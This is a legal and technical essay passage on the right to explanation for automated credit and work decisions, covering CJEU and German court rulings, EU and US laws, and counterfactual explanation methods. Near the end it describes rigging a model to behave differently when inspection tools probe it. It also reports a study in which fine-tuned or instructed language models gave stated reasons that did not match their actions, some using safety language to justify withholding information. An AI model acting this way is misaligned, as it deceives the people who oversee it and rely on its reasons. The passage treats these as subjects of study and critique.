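CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not work out from this how her score had come about, and that the agency had breached Article 15(1)(h) or had at least failed to justify not telling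 her more.

That decision was final and enforceable, so CK applied to the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it. The city refused, saying the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had supplied no further information since the decision. She sued again, this time in the Administrative Court of Vienna, where the judges could not enforce a duty to provide meaningful information without knowing what that information was.

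They appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list of what the agency should disclose: the personal data it had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex; the mathematical formula; the value it had assigned to her on each factor; and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The agency should also supply a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. She had good reason to want a check, because according to the information she had received, her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over 10 euros a month.

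In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR, read together with recital 71, provides "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned. The judges began with the word "meaningful" in Article 15, whose equivalents differ between the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese texts use words for "useful", the Romanian text uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish texts emphasise importance. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another. They also reasoned that, in the context of automated decisions, the right's main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which is hard to do without understanding the reasons for it.

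This ended the academic dispute, at least in law. Wachter and colleagues were right that the recital alone could not create the right, and the CJEU found it in Article 15 instead. But the court reached that result by asking what people need to use their other rights, the approach Selbst and Powles had taken.

A controller now has to explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data. The judges added several details about what this means:

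- The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Handing over a complex formula does not satisfy the duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step.
- The person must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision. The controller cannot refuse because the operations are too complicated.
- For a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

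The last suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another output. For example, the loan applicant could be told that a debt ratio of 20% would have been enough. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had already recommended explanations of this kind. The CJEU said only that the Vienna court could find such an explanation sufficient, so other courts may ask for more.

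The judges said less about how CK could verify what the agency told her. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if a controller could provide false information undetected. The CJEU replied that people can check their own data through the ordinary right of access. It also held that if the agency had used a different profile from the one it showed CK, she was entitled to see that profile and learn why the results differed. But it did not give her the expert's list of comparable scores. If the information includes other people's data or trade secrets, the controller must submit it to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

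An Austrian statute had generally ruled out access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The company can no longer judge its own secrecy claim, which is a real improvement. But a person who suspects that an explanation is false may need an authority or a court to investigate, and few people will go that far over a phone contract worth 120 euros a year.

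CK did go that far. She had an enforceable order from October 2019, but more than five years later the Vienna court still had to determine what the agency must tell her, because the CJEU only interprets EU law and, as the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains, leaves the national court to decide the case. The CJEU's ruling greatly strengthened her claim to an explanation but did not provide one. It also did nothing about the phone contract, and the operator was not a party to the proceedings.

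### The German judgments of October 2026

German civil courts were slow to apply the two rulings. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complained that most of them had carried on as before and found new arguments for old positions. Some judges took a stricter line. The regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025*, 2025) required a credit bureau to explain which inputs had affected a score, how, and with what weight, and did not accept trade secrecy as a defence. In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Dresden ruled largely in favour of four people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. SCHUFA appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

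SCHUFA had already sent the four claimants tables, which Schebitz (2026) describes in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*. The tables contained the scores SCHUFA had passed on to companies over the previous twelve months, the probability that the person would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit applications, current borrowing and length of credit history. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the ratings and combined them. The tables did not show, for example, whether a poor rating for current borrowing had decided the outcome or hardly affected it.

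On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that had gone against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back. SCHUFA had formally won, and for the time being it did not have to disclose anything more. The written reasons are much less favourable to the company than the outcome. Rijo (2026) went through them two days later in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*.

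The judges held that the right to a fuller explanation depends on whether the score was decisive for how a company treated the person. The Dresden court had not established this properly and must now check it for each score. However, the judges made it much easier to prove. According to Hesse (2026) in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, people need only show that a company received their score and made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive. The judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers on this point.

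If the right applies, SCHUFA's tables from 2023 are not enough. Rijo reports that SCHUFA must then explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against one another, and that it cannot refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. This is a considerable change from 2014, when the same court let SCHUFA keep the weights secret. The Dresden court must decide how much detail SCHUFA has to provide.

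The judges found parts of the claimants' requests too vague, so the claimants have to reword them. The judges also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers who want to know their own creditworthiness. Their doubt seems consistent with the CJEU's reasoning, since banks don't receive the base score and so can't reject anyone because of it.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), welcomes the rule on proof and compares it to lightning and thunder: if a refusal comes soon after a score, one may assume the score caused it. But Hubrig considers another aspect of the judgments a serious mistake, because people who merely want to know how SCHUFA assesses them have no right to find out until they have lost a loan or a flat. In Hubrig's view, this turns a way to control powerful institutions in advance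 into a way to limit the damage afterwards.

The criticism is persuasive, though much of it should be aimed at the GDPR. Article 15(1)(h) refers to automated decisions as Article 22 defines them, and a score that has not affected anyone is hard to fit into that definition. The text leaves some room for a broader reading, because controllers must provide the information "at least" in those cases. Articles 13 and 14 also require controllers to inform people before any decision. That information will inevitably be general, for the reason Wachter and colleagues gave, so someone who has not been refused anything will probably be unable to get the details of her own score.

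The 2023 tables described a scoring model that SCHUFA began to replace in spring 2026 with one it presents as more transparent. The vzbv paper, from June 2026, already deals with complaints about how comprehensible the new score is. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. Hubrig points out that neither change makes the judgments obsolete, because the judges were interpreting the GDPR and their interpretation also applies to the new score.

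### Whom the right does not help

The right to explanation applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer receives the score, reads the file, talks to the applicant and then refuses the loan, Article 22 does not apply, and generally neither does the duty to explain the logic. A bank cannot avoid these rules by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, which the CJEU cited in the Dun & Bradstreet case, require more than token involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA ruling also narrows the exception by treating the score itself as the decision if the bank relies on it heavily enough.

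Human review can range from a rubber stamp to a real decision, and the cases so far do not establish where the boundary lies. An officer who overturns one refusal in fifty has presumably followed the score in almost all cases, while one who overturns one in five may not have. The second officer's customers have a weaker claim to an explanation, although the score probably harmed most of them just as much. They can still ask for their data, and they may have rights under other laws, such as Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which does not require the decision to be fully automated.

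Even when a person's claim to an explanation is beyond doubt, none of these provisions obliges the controller to decide differently if the explanation reveals something wrong. Article 22(3) lets the person contest the decision and obtain human review, but it sets no standard for when the reviewer must change the outcome. How much people can achieve by contesting a decision is therefore a separate matter from how good their explanation is, as are the fines that authorities can impose and the damages that people can claim under Article 82.

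The loan applicant is better off than most, because her complaint is about a fact. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives her a right to have the 40% corrected, but not a right to the loan. If the bureau had correctly recorded her ratio as 20%, but the model had treated that as a sign of high risk for no good reason, the bureau could have explained this to her clearly and honestly, in full compliance with Article 15. She would still have had a bad decision, with no factual error to correct.

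### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both adopt it, and they can change or drop parts of it.

Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission's proposal would instead state that controllers may make such decisions, but only on the same three grounds: contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. Since the CJEU already treats the present text as a prohibition with exceptions, the rewording alone would not change much.

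The proposal would change the wording on contracts more. Currently, an automated decision must be necessary for the contract, which is difficult for a bank to show if an employee could just as well have decided. Under the proposal, the bank could rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision. More lenders could then lawfully automate their refusals without asking for consent.

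This would not necessarily weaken the right to explanation, which depends on a decision being automated. If banks replaced loan officers with models, more of their customers would be entitled to an explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. A less conspicuous change in the same package could do more harm. It would let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting her data. The loan applicant wants to know what is in her file because she wants a loan. A bureau could try to argue that this is such a purpose, and she might have to go to court to prove otherwise.

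## Explanation duties in AI, credit and employment law

Several laws besides the GDPR entitle people to reasons. American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before borrowers were scored with machine learning. The EU has since put explanation duties into three more laws. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use. The Consumer Credit Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, covers most consumer loans other than mortgages. The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, covers people who get their work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. These four laws differ most in what they require after the explanation is given.

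| Law | What triggers the duty | What the person must learn | Review | Remedy for a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse action rules | Any refusal of credit, with or without a computer | The specific principal reasons | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | None |
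| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | How the assessment works and how it affected the decision | On request, by the lender | None |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision that an automated system took or supported | The reasons, in writing for the most serious decisions | On request, with a reply within two weeks | Correction or compensation, if the decision infringed the worker's rights |

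### American credit law: reasons without reconsideration

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating against women, and in 1976 it added a duty to give reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. These rules apply whether a loan officer or a model made the decision, so American courts don't have to determine how much human involvement would exempt a decision.

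According to a 1976 Senate committee report, the reasons were meant to discourage discrimination, show applicants where their finances fell short, and give them a chance to correct any misinformation the lender had acted on. The woman in the loan case needs that chance.

The notice might not help her much. Regulation B does not let the bank say only that her score was too low, but the bank could choose "excessive obligations in relation to income" from the official sample form without mentioning the 40%. She would be more likely to find the error through the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires the bank to name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute its contents. The bank must also tell her that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give her the reasons for it. The CJEU took nearly the opposite position in the SCHUFA case, where it treated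 a score that determines the outcome as the bureau's own decision.

The federal guidance on models comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In a May 2022 circular, the agency took the position that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, from September 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest item on the sample form when that item does not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague. The agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so readers need to check an old circular's status before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons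 comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

A lender that sends no reasons may have to pay damages, including punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. It complies with the notice rules if it gives accurate reasons for refusing credit, even if the refusal was a mistake. The Act also prohibits discrimination, but a bank that refused credit because it believed a false debt ratio has not discriminated. The notice rules are close to the definition of accountability that Lindberg distilled, in which the sanction is for failing to explain.

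### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to explain certain decisions. Under the consolidated text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. These include systems for hiring, education, policing and credit scoring, but the article excludes those for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

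She can then obtain an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An employer might have to tell a rejected candidate that software ranked the applications, that a recruiter read only the top twenty, and that hers ranked thirty-fifth because she lacked a certificate. The recruiter's involvement would not defeat her claim, although it might under Article 22 of the GDPR. She would learn where in the process she had lost, but the article gives her no right to have her application reconsidered and sets no deadline for the explanation.

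Article 86 of the AI Act is in a section headed "Remedies", which also lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, a body that enforces the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that several member states have yet to appoint authorities for certain systems.

The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A legal opinion published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that the article matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. For the loan applicant, the Consumer Credit Directive covers most of what the GDPR does not. Article 86 addresses a deployer that takes the decision itself, but in her case the bureau runs the model and the bank refuses the loan, so it is unclear whether either is such a deployer. A court could solve this by treating the score as the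 decision, but then she would usually have a claim under the GDPR.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act began to apply. The amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which will apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not affect it.

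Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III legally "high-risk", is in one of the postponed sections. In a presentation to member states, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the European Commission reasoned that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. On that reading, Article 86 may already apply, but it has no practical effect because nobody is subject to it. The Commission was describing its proposal, but the adopted amendment postpones the same sections. A claimant could argue that Annex III is already part of the law and that Article 86 refers to it directly. The Commission's reading seems better, because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed there.

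Even in December 2027, many people may get nothing from Article 86. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that first sells a scoring model in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so a bank or bureau using the model would apparently owe no explanation under Article 86 either. The exemption's reach will depend heavily on how much retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

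### Consumer credit: an explanation and a second look

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The customer can request human intervention, which consists of three safeguards, as Guillem Izquierdo notes in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*. She can do the following: obtain a clear explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision; give her own point of view; and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

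A lender that rejects an application must inform the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her about her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The loan applicant would not have to discover these rights herself.

She could write to the bank that her debt ratio is 20%, enclose documents that prove it and request a review. Article 18 also requires lenders to use accurate information and to verify it appropriately, if necessary against independent documents. The bank could no longer dismiss her objection by saying that the 40% came from the bureau. It would also have to explain the assessment itself, although it may not know how the bureau calculated the score. Banks that buy scores will probably need contracts that entitle them to this information.

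The lender reviews its own decision, and Article 18 neither sets a deadline for the review nor obliges the lender to grant the loan if the original assessment was wrong. Once a lender has granted a loan, however, it cannot cancel it or change it to the borrower's detriment because it assessed her incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. An applicant who was wrongly refused can only ask for a review. The difference has a reason, since only the borrower has a contract, but it gives less protection to the person with the stronger grievance.

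These rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, but a customer generally cannot rely on a directive against a private bank until it is written into national law. The Commission began infringement proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to notify full transposition, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. Austria has since passed a Consumer Credit Act to implement the directive, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) by Handelsverband, the country's retail association. The Commission gave Spain a two-month deadline in the autumn, according to the news site Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026). The starting date still passed without a Spanish reform, as Qué! reported the next day in *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026), so rejected applicants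 in Spain must wait for rights that those in Austria should already have.

### Platform work: a duty to put the decision right

The Platform Work Directive goes further. Suppose the loan applicant also delivers meals for a platform, which suspends her account after its software records another courier's missed deliveries under her name. The directive requires a human to make the decision to suspend her, though software may recommend it. The platform must give her written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The same rules apply if it terminates her account or refuses to pay her for work she has done. An oral explanation is enough for less serious decisions that an automated system made or supported.

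The platform must also give her a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with. This person must have the training, competence and authority to do the job. She can request a review, and the platform must then send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks.

If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it without delay and within two weeks at the latest. If it cannot, it must offer her adequate compensation for the damage. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean modifying the software or no longer using it. None of the other three laws links an individual's complaint to repairing the system behind the decision. For example, a bank that reconsidered the loan applicant's case would not have to check how many other customers had a false debt ratio on file.

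Article 11 still does not guarantee her a good outcome. The platform conducts the review, and if it denies having infringed her rights, she will need an authority or a court to decide. The article also excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. That regulation has its own rules on reasons and complaints. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Given their record with the Consumer Credit Directive, some probably missed the deadline.

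### What a duty to correct depends on

The EU adopted the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive within five months of each other, but attached a duty to correct only to the directive's right to explanation. Legislators evidently treat explanation and remedy as separable. This separation matters even though someone who gets an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act can use it to sue under another law, because that law may not cover the error. A rejected job candidate who discovers evidence of discrimination could sue under discrimination law, but one who discovers an ordinary mistake might have no claim at all.

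Credit and work also differ in what the law can require an organisation to restore. A platform must correct decisions that infringe a worker's rights, some of which she already holds before the decision, such as the right to be paid for completed deliveries. A loan applicant generally has no right to credit, so copying the platform rule into credit law would seldom help someone who was refused a loan by mistake.

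They would first have to define a wrongful refusal. One possible definition is a refusal that is based on a false figure and that the lender would not have made with the correct one. The loan applicant's case meets both conditions. The Consumer Credit Directive already contains part of this standard because it requires accurate figures, but Article 18 only lets her ask for a review.

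## Explaining a model's output and justifying a decision

The laws on explanation leave lenders some freedom over how to explain a refusal. A lender with a simple model can work out the explanation from the model itself. A lender with a black-box model usually needs a post-hoc explanation, and computer scientists have developed many methods for producing one. At their best, these methods show how a model turned someone's data into a score, but they don't show that the lender was right to refuse a loan because of that score.

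Suppose the vendor's model computes the loan applicant's score like this:

$$\text{score} = 600 + 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt ratio} + 5 \times \text{years in the job}$$

Income is in thousands of euros a year and the debt ratio is in percent. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 620. The applicant earns 40,000 euros and has had her job for three years. With the false debt ratio of 40%, her score is 600 + 80 − 120 + 15 = 575. With the true ratio of 20%, it would be 635, and she would get the loan. Real credit models are usually more complicated, but this one is simple enough for a reader to check every explanation by hand.

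### Matching the model

Doshi-Velez and colleagues set two technical requirements for the kind of explanation that courts and regulators need, one of which is that it be local, meaning that it covers a single decision. For example, payment history may account for one person's refusal and low income for another's, even though the same model scored both.

An explanation should also be counterfactually faithful, meaning that it correctly predicts what the model would do if the inputs were slightly different. The model takes the applicant's data $x$ and outputs $\hat{y}$. The explanation is a simple rule that takes the same $x$ and gives its own prediction, $\tilde{y}$. The rule is faithful if $\tilde{y}$ equals $\hat{y}$ both for her actual data and for slightly changed versions of them.

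For the loan applicant, "refuse if the debt ratio is above 25%" is a faithful rule, because with her income and job the model refuses above 25% and approves at or below it. "Refuse if she rents her home" might also match the model's decision on her actual data. But if a tester lowered her debt ratio to 24%, the model would approve her and the renting rule would still refuse her. Anyone who can run the model can test an explanation this way. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that regulators could require faithful explanations in a certain proportion of cases, which would allow more complex logic in the few that need it.

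A rule that matches the model's behaviour for one applicant may not match it for another. Someone with the same 40% debt ratio and three years in the job, but an income of 80,000 euros, would score 655 and get the loan. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, warn that such approximations can badly mislead people who don't know when they no longer hold.

Some popular explanation methods assign a single number to the importance of each input. A borrowed example about identifying a bee shows what that number can leave out. You believe a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If you hear that it has three wings, you will probably assume that it lost one. If you hear that it has two, you may decide that it is a fly. You will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single number for wings could describe this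 reasoning, because their importance depends on how many are missing and on the legs.

### The nearest change that would have helped

A counterfactual explanation avoids part of this difficulty because it describes only one alternative. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. That same year, Wachter and Mittelstadt denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation. In the paper's example, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered them a loan if their income had been £45,000. Any input the explanation doesn't mention keeps its original value.

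Many changes to the inputs would produce a different result, so the method looks for a small one. It searches for the altered data $x'$ that solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f_w$ is the model with weights $w$, and $y'$ is the score the person needs. The first term is large when the model's score for the altered data is far from $y'$. The second, $d$, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. In practice the computer solves the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time to increase the penalty for missing the target, until the score is close enough to $y'$.

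Somebody has to decide what "far" means, since a percentage point of debt and a year of work have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

To compute the median absolute deviation (MAD) of income, one finds the median income in the data, then how far each person's income is from it, and then the median of those differences. A change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to understand.

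The choice of distance measure matters a great deal in practice. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small black-box model, a neural network with 941 weights. It predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race. With a plain squared distance, which ignores how much each input varies, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, to get an average prediction. Adjusting for the variation produced more sensible values.

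### Three true explanations of one refusal

The loan applicant is 45 points short. She can make up the difference by changing any one of three inputs. The table uses assumed typical variations among the bank's applicants of 10 percentage points, 10,000 euros and 3 years.

| Input | In her file | Needed for 620 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 40% | 25% | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 |
| Income | 40,000 euros | 62,500 euros | 22.5 ÷ 10 = 2.25 |
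| Years in the job | 3 | 12 | 9 ÷ 3 = 3 |

By this measure, the nearest change is to the debt ratio. Suppose the bank's applicants had more similar debt ratios, with a typical variation of 5 points instead of 10. The distance for the debt ratio would double to 3, and the nearest change would be an income of 62,500 euros. The applicant would get a different explanation even though her file and the model were the same. With a plain squared distance, she would get a mix of changes: an income of about 42,400 euros, a debt ratio of 36.4% and 8.9 years in the job.

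All of these explanations are true and counterfactually faithful, and the bank picks which one to give. Only an explanation that mentions her debt ratio could lead her to the mistake, which matters if she wants to challenge the refusal. If the bank tells her that she needed 12 years in her job, she may give up.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because a single one may concern something they can't change. This would help here, since the bank could easily list all three inputs. Listing every input gets harder as models grow. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes an imaginary scoring system with eight factors, in which an applicant falls one point short. Improving any factor would have changed the result, so all eight are "principal reasons" for the refusal under American credit law. But the Federal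 Reserve Board, the central bank body that first wrote the rules, thought more than four reasons were unlikely to help anyone. The lender therefore has to leave some out, and the choice among equally valid reasons is arbitrary.

### Why the weights are what they are

Porter and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation, using the example of a system that recommends treatment for diabetes. A descriptive explanation reports what happened (the system recommended insulin). A causal explanation connects an event to its effect (the insulin lowered the patient's glucose). A normative explanation gives reasons why the treatment was right, such as that simpler treatments had failed and insulin would probably preserve the patient's life.

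For the loan applicant, a descriptive explanation is that her score was 575 and the bank refused her. A causal explanation is that a debt ratio of 25% would have raised her score to 620. A normative explanation would have to show that it was right to refuse a loan to someone in her position. Explanation methods help describe the decision and approximately identify its causes. People have to supply the normative reasons, and Porter and colleagues worry that they may use the output of these methods to avoid doing so.

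The formula for counterfactuals shows the limit. Training adjusts the weights to fit the records of past borrowers. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data, without using the records of who repaid. Suppose an engineer mistyped the weight on the debt ratio as 3 when the records supported 1. With a weight of 1, the applicant would score 655 and get the loan, even with the false debt ratio of 40%. But the method would use the mistyped weight and report that she needed a ratio of 25%. That report would describe the model accurately, even though the model's weight was wrong.

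To justify the 3, the bank could show that borrowers with higher debt ratios default more often, and that the model has predicted defaults well among people like the applicant. It would also need a reason for setting the limit at 620, which depends on how many good customers it is willing to turn away to avoid a bad one. And it might have to defend giving points for years in the same job, which disadvantages people who have recently returned to work after raising children.

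Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that justification concerns the use of a model as a whole, for everyone it might affect. Part of justification concerns reliability, which experts assess from the model's track record without necessarily understanding how it works inside. The rest is moral, and includes whether the model predicts the right thing. For example, some American health programmes used patients' past costs to estimate how much care they needed, although the two can differ. A counterfactual explanation for an individual patient would not reveal that the developers had chosen the wrong target.

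Huang and Grote acknowledge that another philosopher, Dishaw, disagrees and thinks a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. The loan case supports Dishaw on this point. Even if the vendor's model were accurate, fair and well tested, the refusal would be unjustified because the 40% was false. Justifying the refusal requires both a defensible model and correct facts about the applicant.

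### Rules that people can read but not defend

Making a model's rules readable does not by itself justify them. Selbst and Barocas separate two properties that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too many and too complex for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. Explanation methods can make a model less inscrutable, but it may still be nonintuitive.

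Their best example is a real American credit scoring system from around 1980, which awarded points for how long applicants had lived at their address. People who had moved in less than six months ago got 39 points. Those who had been there between six months and about a year and a half got 30, and those who had been there up to about three and a half years got 27. Applicants had to stay seven and a half years to reach 39 again. Anyone can apply this rule, but it doesn't show why someone who moved in last month should be a safer borrower than someone who moved in two years ago. There may have been a good reason, such as that people who have just rented or bought a home have often passed somebody else's credit check.

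Explanation can still help people find a bad rule. Selbst and Barocas describe a model that Rich Caruana and other researchers trained to predict which pneumonia patients were most at risk. The model assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma. The researchers could read the model, saw that this made no medical sense, and worked out the cause. Asthma patients watch their breathing closely, so they had come to hospital earlier, and doctors had treated them more urgently. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care could have sent these patients home.

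The researchers recognised the error because they already knew something about asthma. According to Selbst and Barocas, explanation usually leads to justification in this way, with people comparing the rule to their intuition. This works for rules that are obviously good or bad. But companies value machine learning largely because it finds patterns nobody expected, and intuition is a poor guide to those. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Such a record could show a regulator where the 3 came from, which no explanation of the loan applicant's score could do.

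Lawyers have another reason to separate explanation from justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that the law requires reasons mainly because of their effect on the person who decides. A judge who must write an opinion tends to think more carefully, and may change the decision if she can't find a good argument for it. An explanation that a separate method produces afterwards cannot influence the model's output in this way, but it can make the decision look more authoritative, so that people accept a refusal they should have questioned.

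This argument underestimates how a duty to explain can influence the people who build models. Selbst and Barocas observe that credit scoring appears to avoid very complex models, probably because American law requires lenders to give reasons. The duty evidently influenced the choice of model before any particular applicant asked for an explanation.

### Explanations that mislead

Suppose the vendor's model also subtracts 30 points from anyone born abroad. A man who would otherwise score 630 gets 600, and the bank refuses him a loan. The bank tells him, truthfully, that he would have got the loan if he had earned 10,000 euros more. It doesn't tell him that he would also have got it without the deduction for being born abroad.

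Wachter and colleagues warned about this. In their test on law students, the counterfactuals for Black students involved race. One student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28 would have received an average prediction with a grade average of 3.4, an exam score of 33.4 and white skin. Because these counterfactuals changed the student's race, they were good evidence that the network's predictions depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, even though the same network had scored them. An explanation that omits a forbidden factor is therefore not evidence that the factor had no effect.

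A lender can also conceal discrimination without using the forbidden factor directly. Selbst and Barocas point out that a lender that relied on race would have to lie about its reasons. One that relied on a factor closely associated with race could state that factor honestly and not mention the association.

Developers can also deliberately deceive inspectors. Many explanation methods work by feeding a model artificial inputs and recording its outputs. Some of these inputs look nothing like a real person's data, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. A dishonest developer could write software that ignores place of birth when it detects such an input but still penalises real applicants for it. Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests in much the same way. An inspector who relied on the explanation method would find nothing wrong. To detect the penalty, the inspector would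 have to compare the outcomes of real applicants.

In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that trying to make explanations give people practical advice has ethical drawbacks and can lead to what they call explanation hacking. They would rather have explanations aim at understanding. In the loan case, a bank might exploit its choice between two true explanations. A bank that sells debt consolidation loans has a reason to tell the applicant to reduce her debt, while one that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to mention her years in the job, which she can't dispute.

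Even an honest bank may struggle to give consistent explanations. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note that different post-hoc methods can explain the same decision differently, and that a single method may offer several explanations. An explanation's advice can also go out of date because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that if many rejected applicants make the recommended changes, a model retrained on the resulting data may set a different cutoff. The loan applicant might reach 620 after two years of effort and find that the bank now requires 640.

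### Reasons written by language models

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can explain its own answers in fluent prose. These explanations are further output from the same model and may not describe how it reached the answer, even though they read like a decision-maker's own reasons. Researchers were already questioning their reliability in 2023.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, examined how easily such reasons change. They took three fairly small models, with 9 to 12 billion parameters, and gave two versions of each extra training, one on everyday rules about fairness and cheating from online discussions, and the other on reversed rules that favoured self-interest. They then presented the models with 100 dilemmas. In half of them, an AI assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. In the other half, a personnel system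 finds that favouritism decided an appointment. The model had to say whether it would reveal the information, and why.

The models trained on reversed rules shifted from citing safety to citing self-interest. Standing instructions from the operator could suppress these reasons or bring them out, and could also make the original models abandon their safe behaviour. In all three models, the researchers found systematic mismatches between the chosen action and the stated reason. Some models also used safety terms, such as "setting boundaries", to defend withholding information from people.

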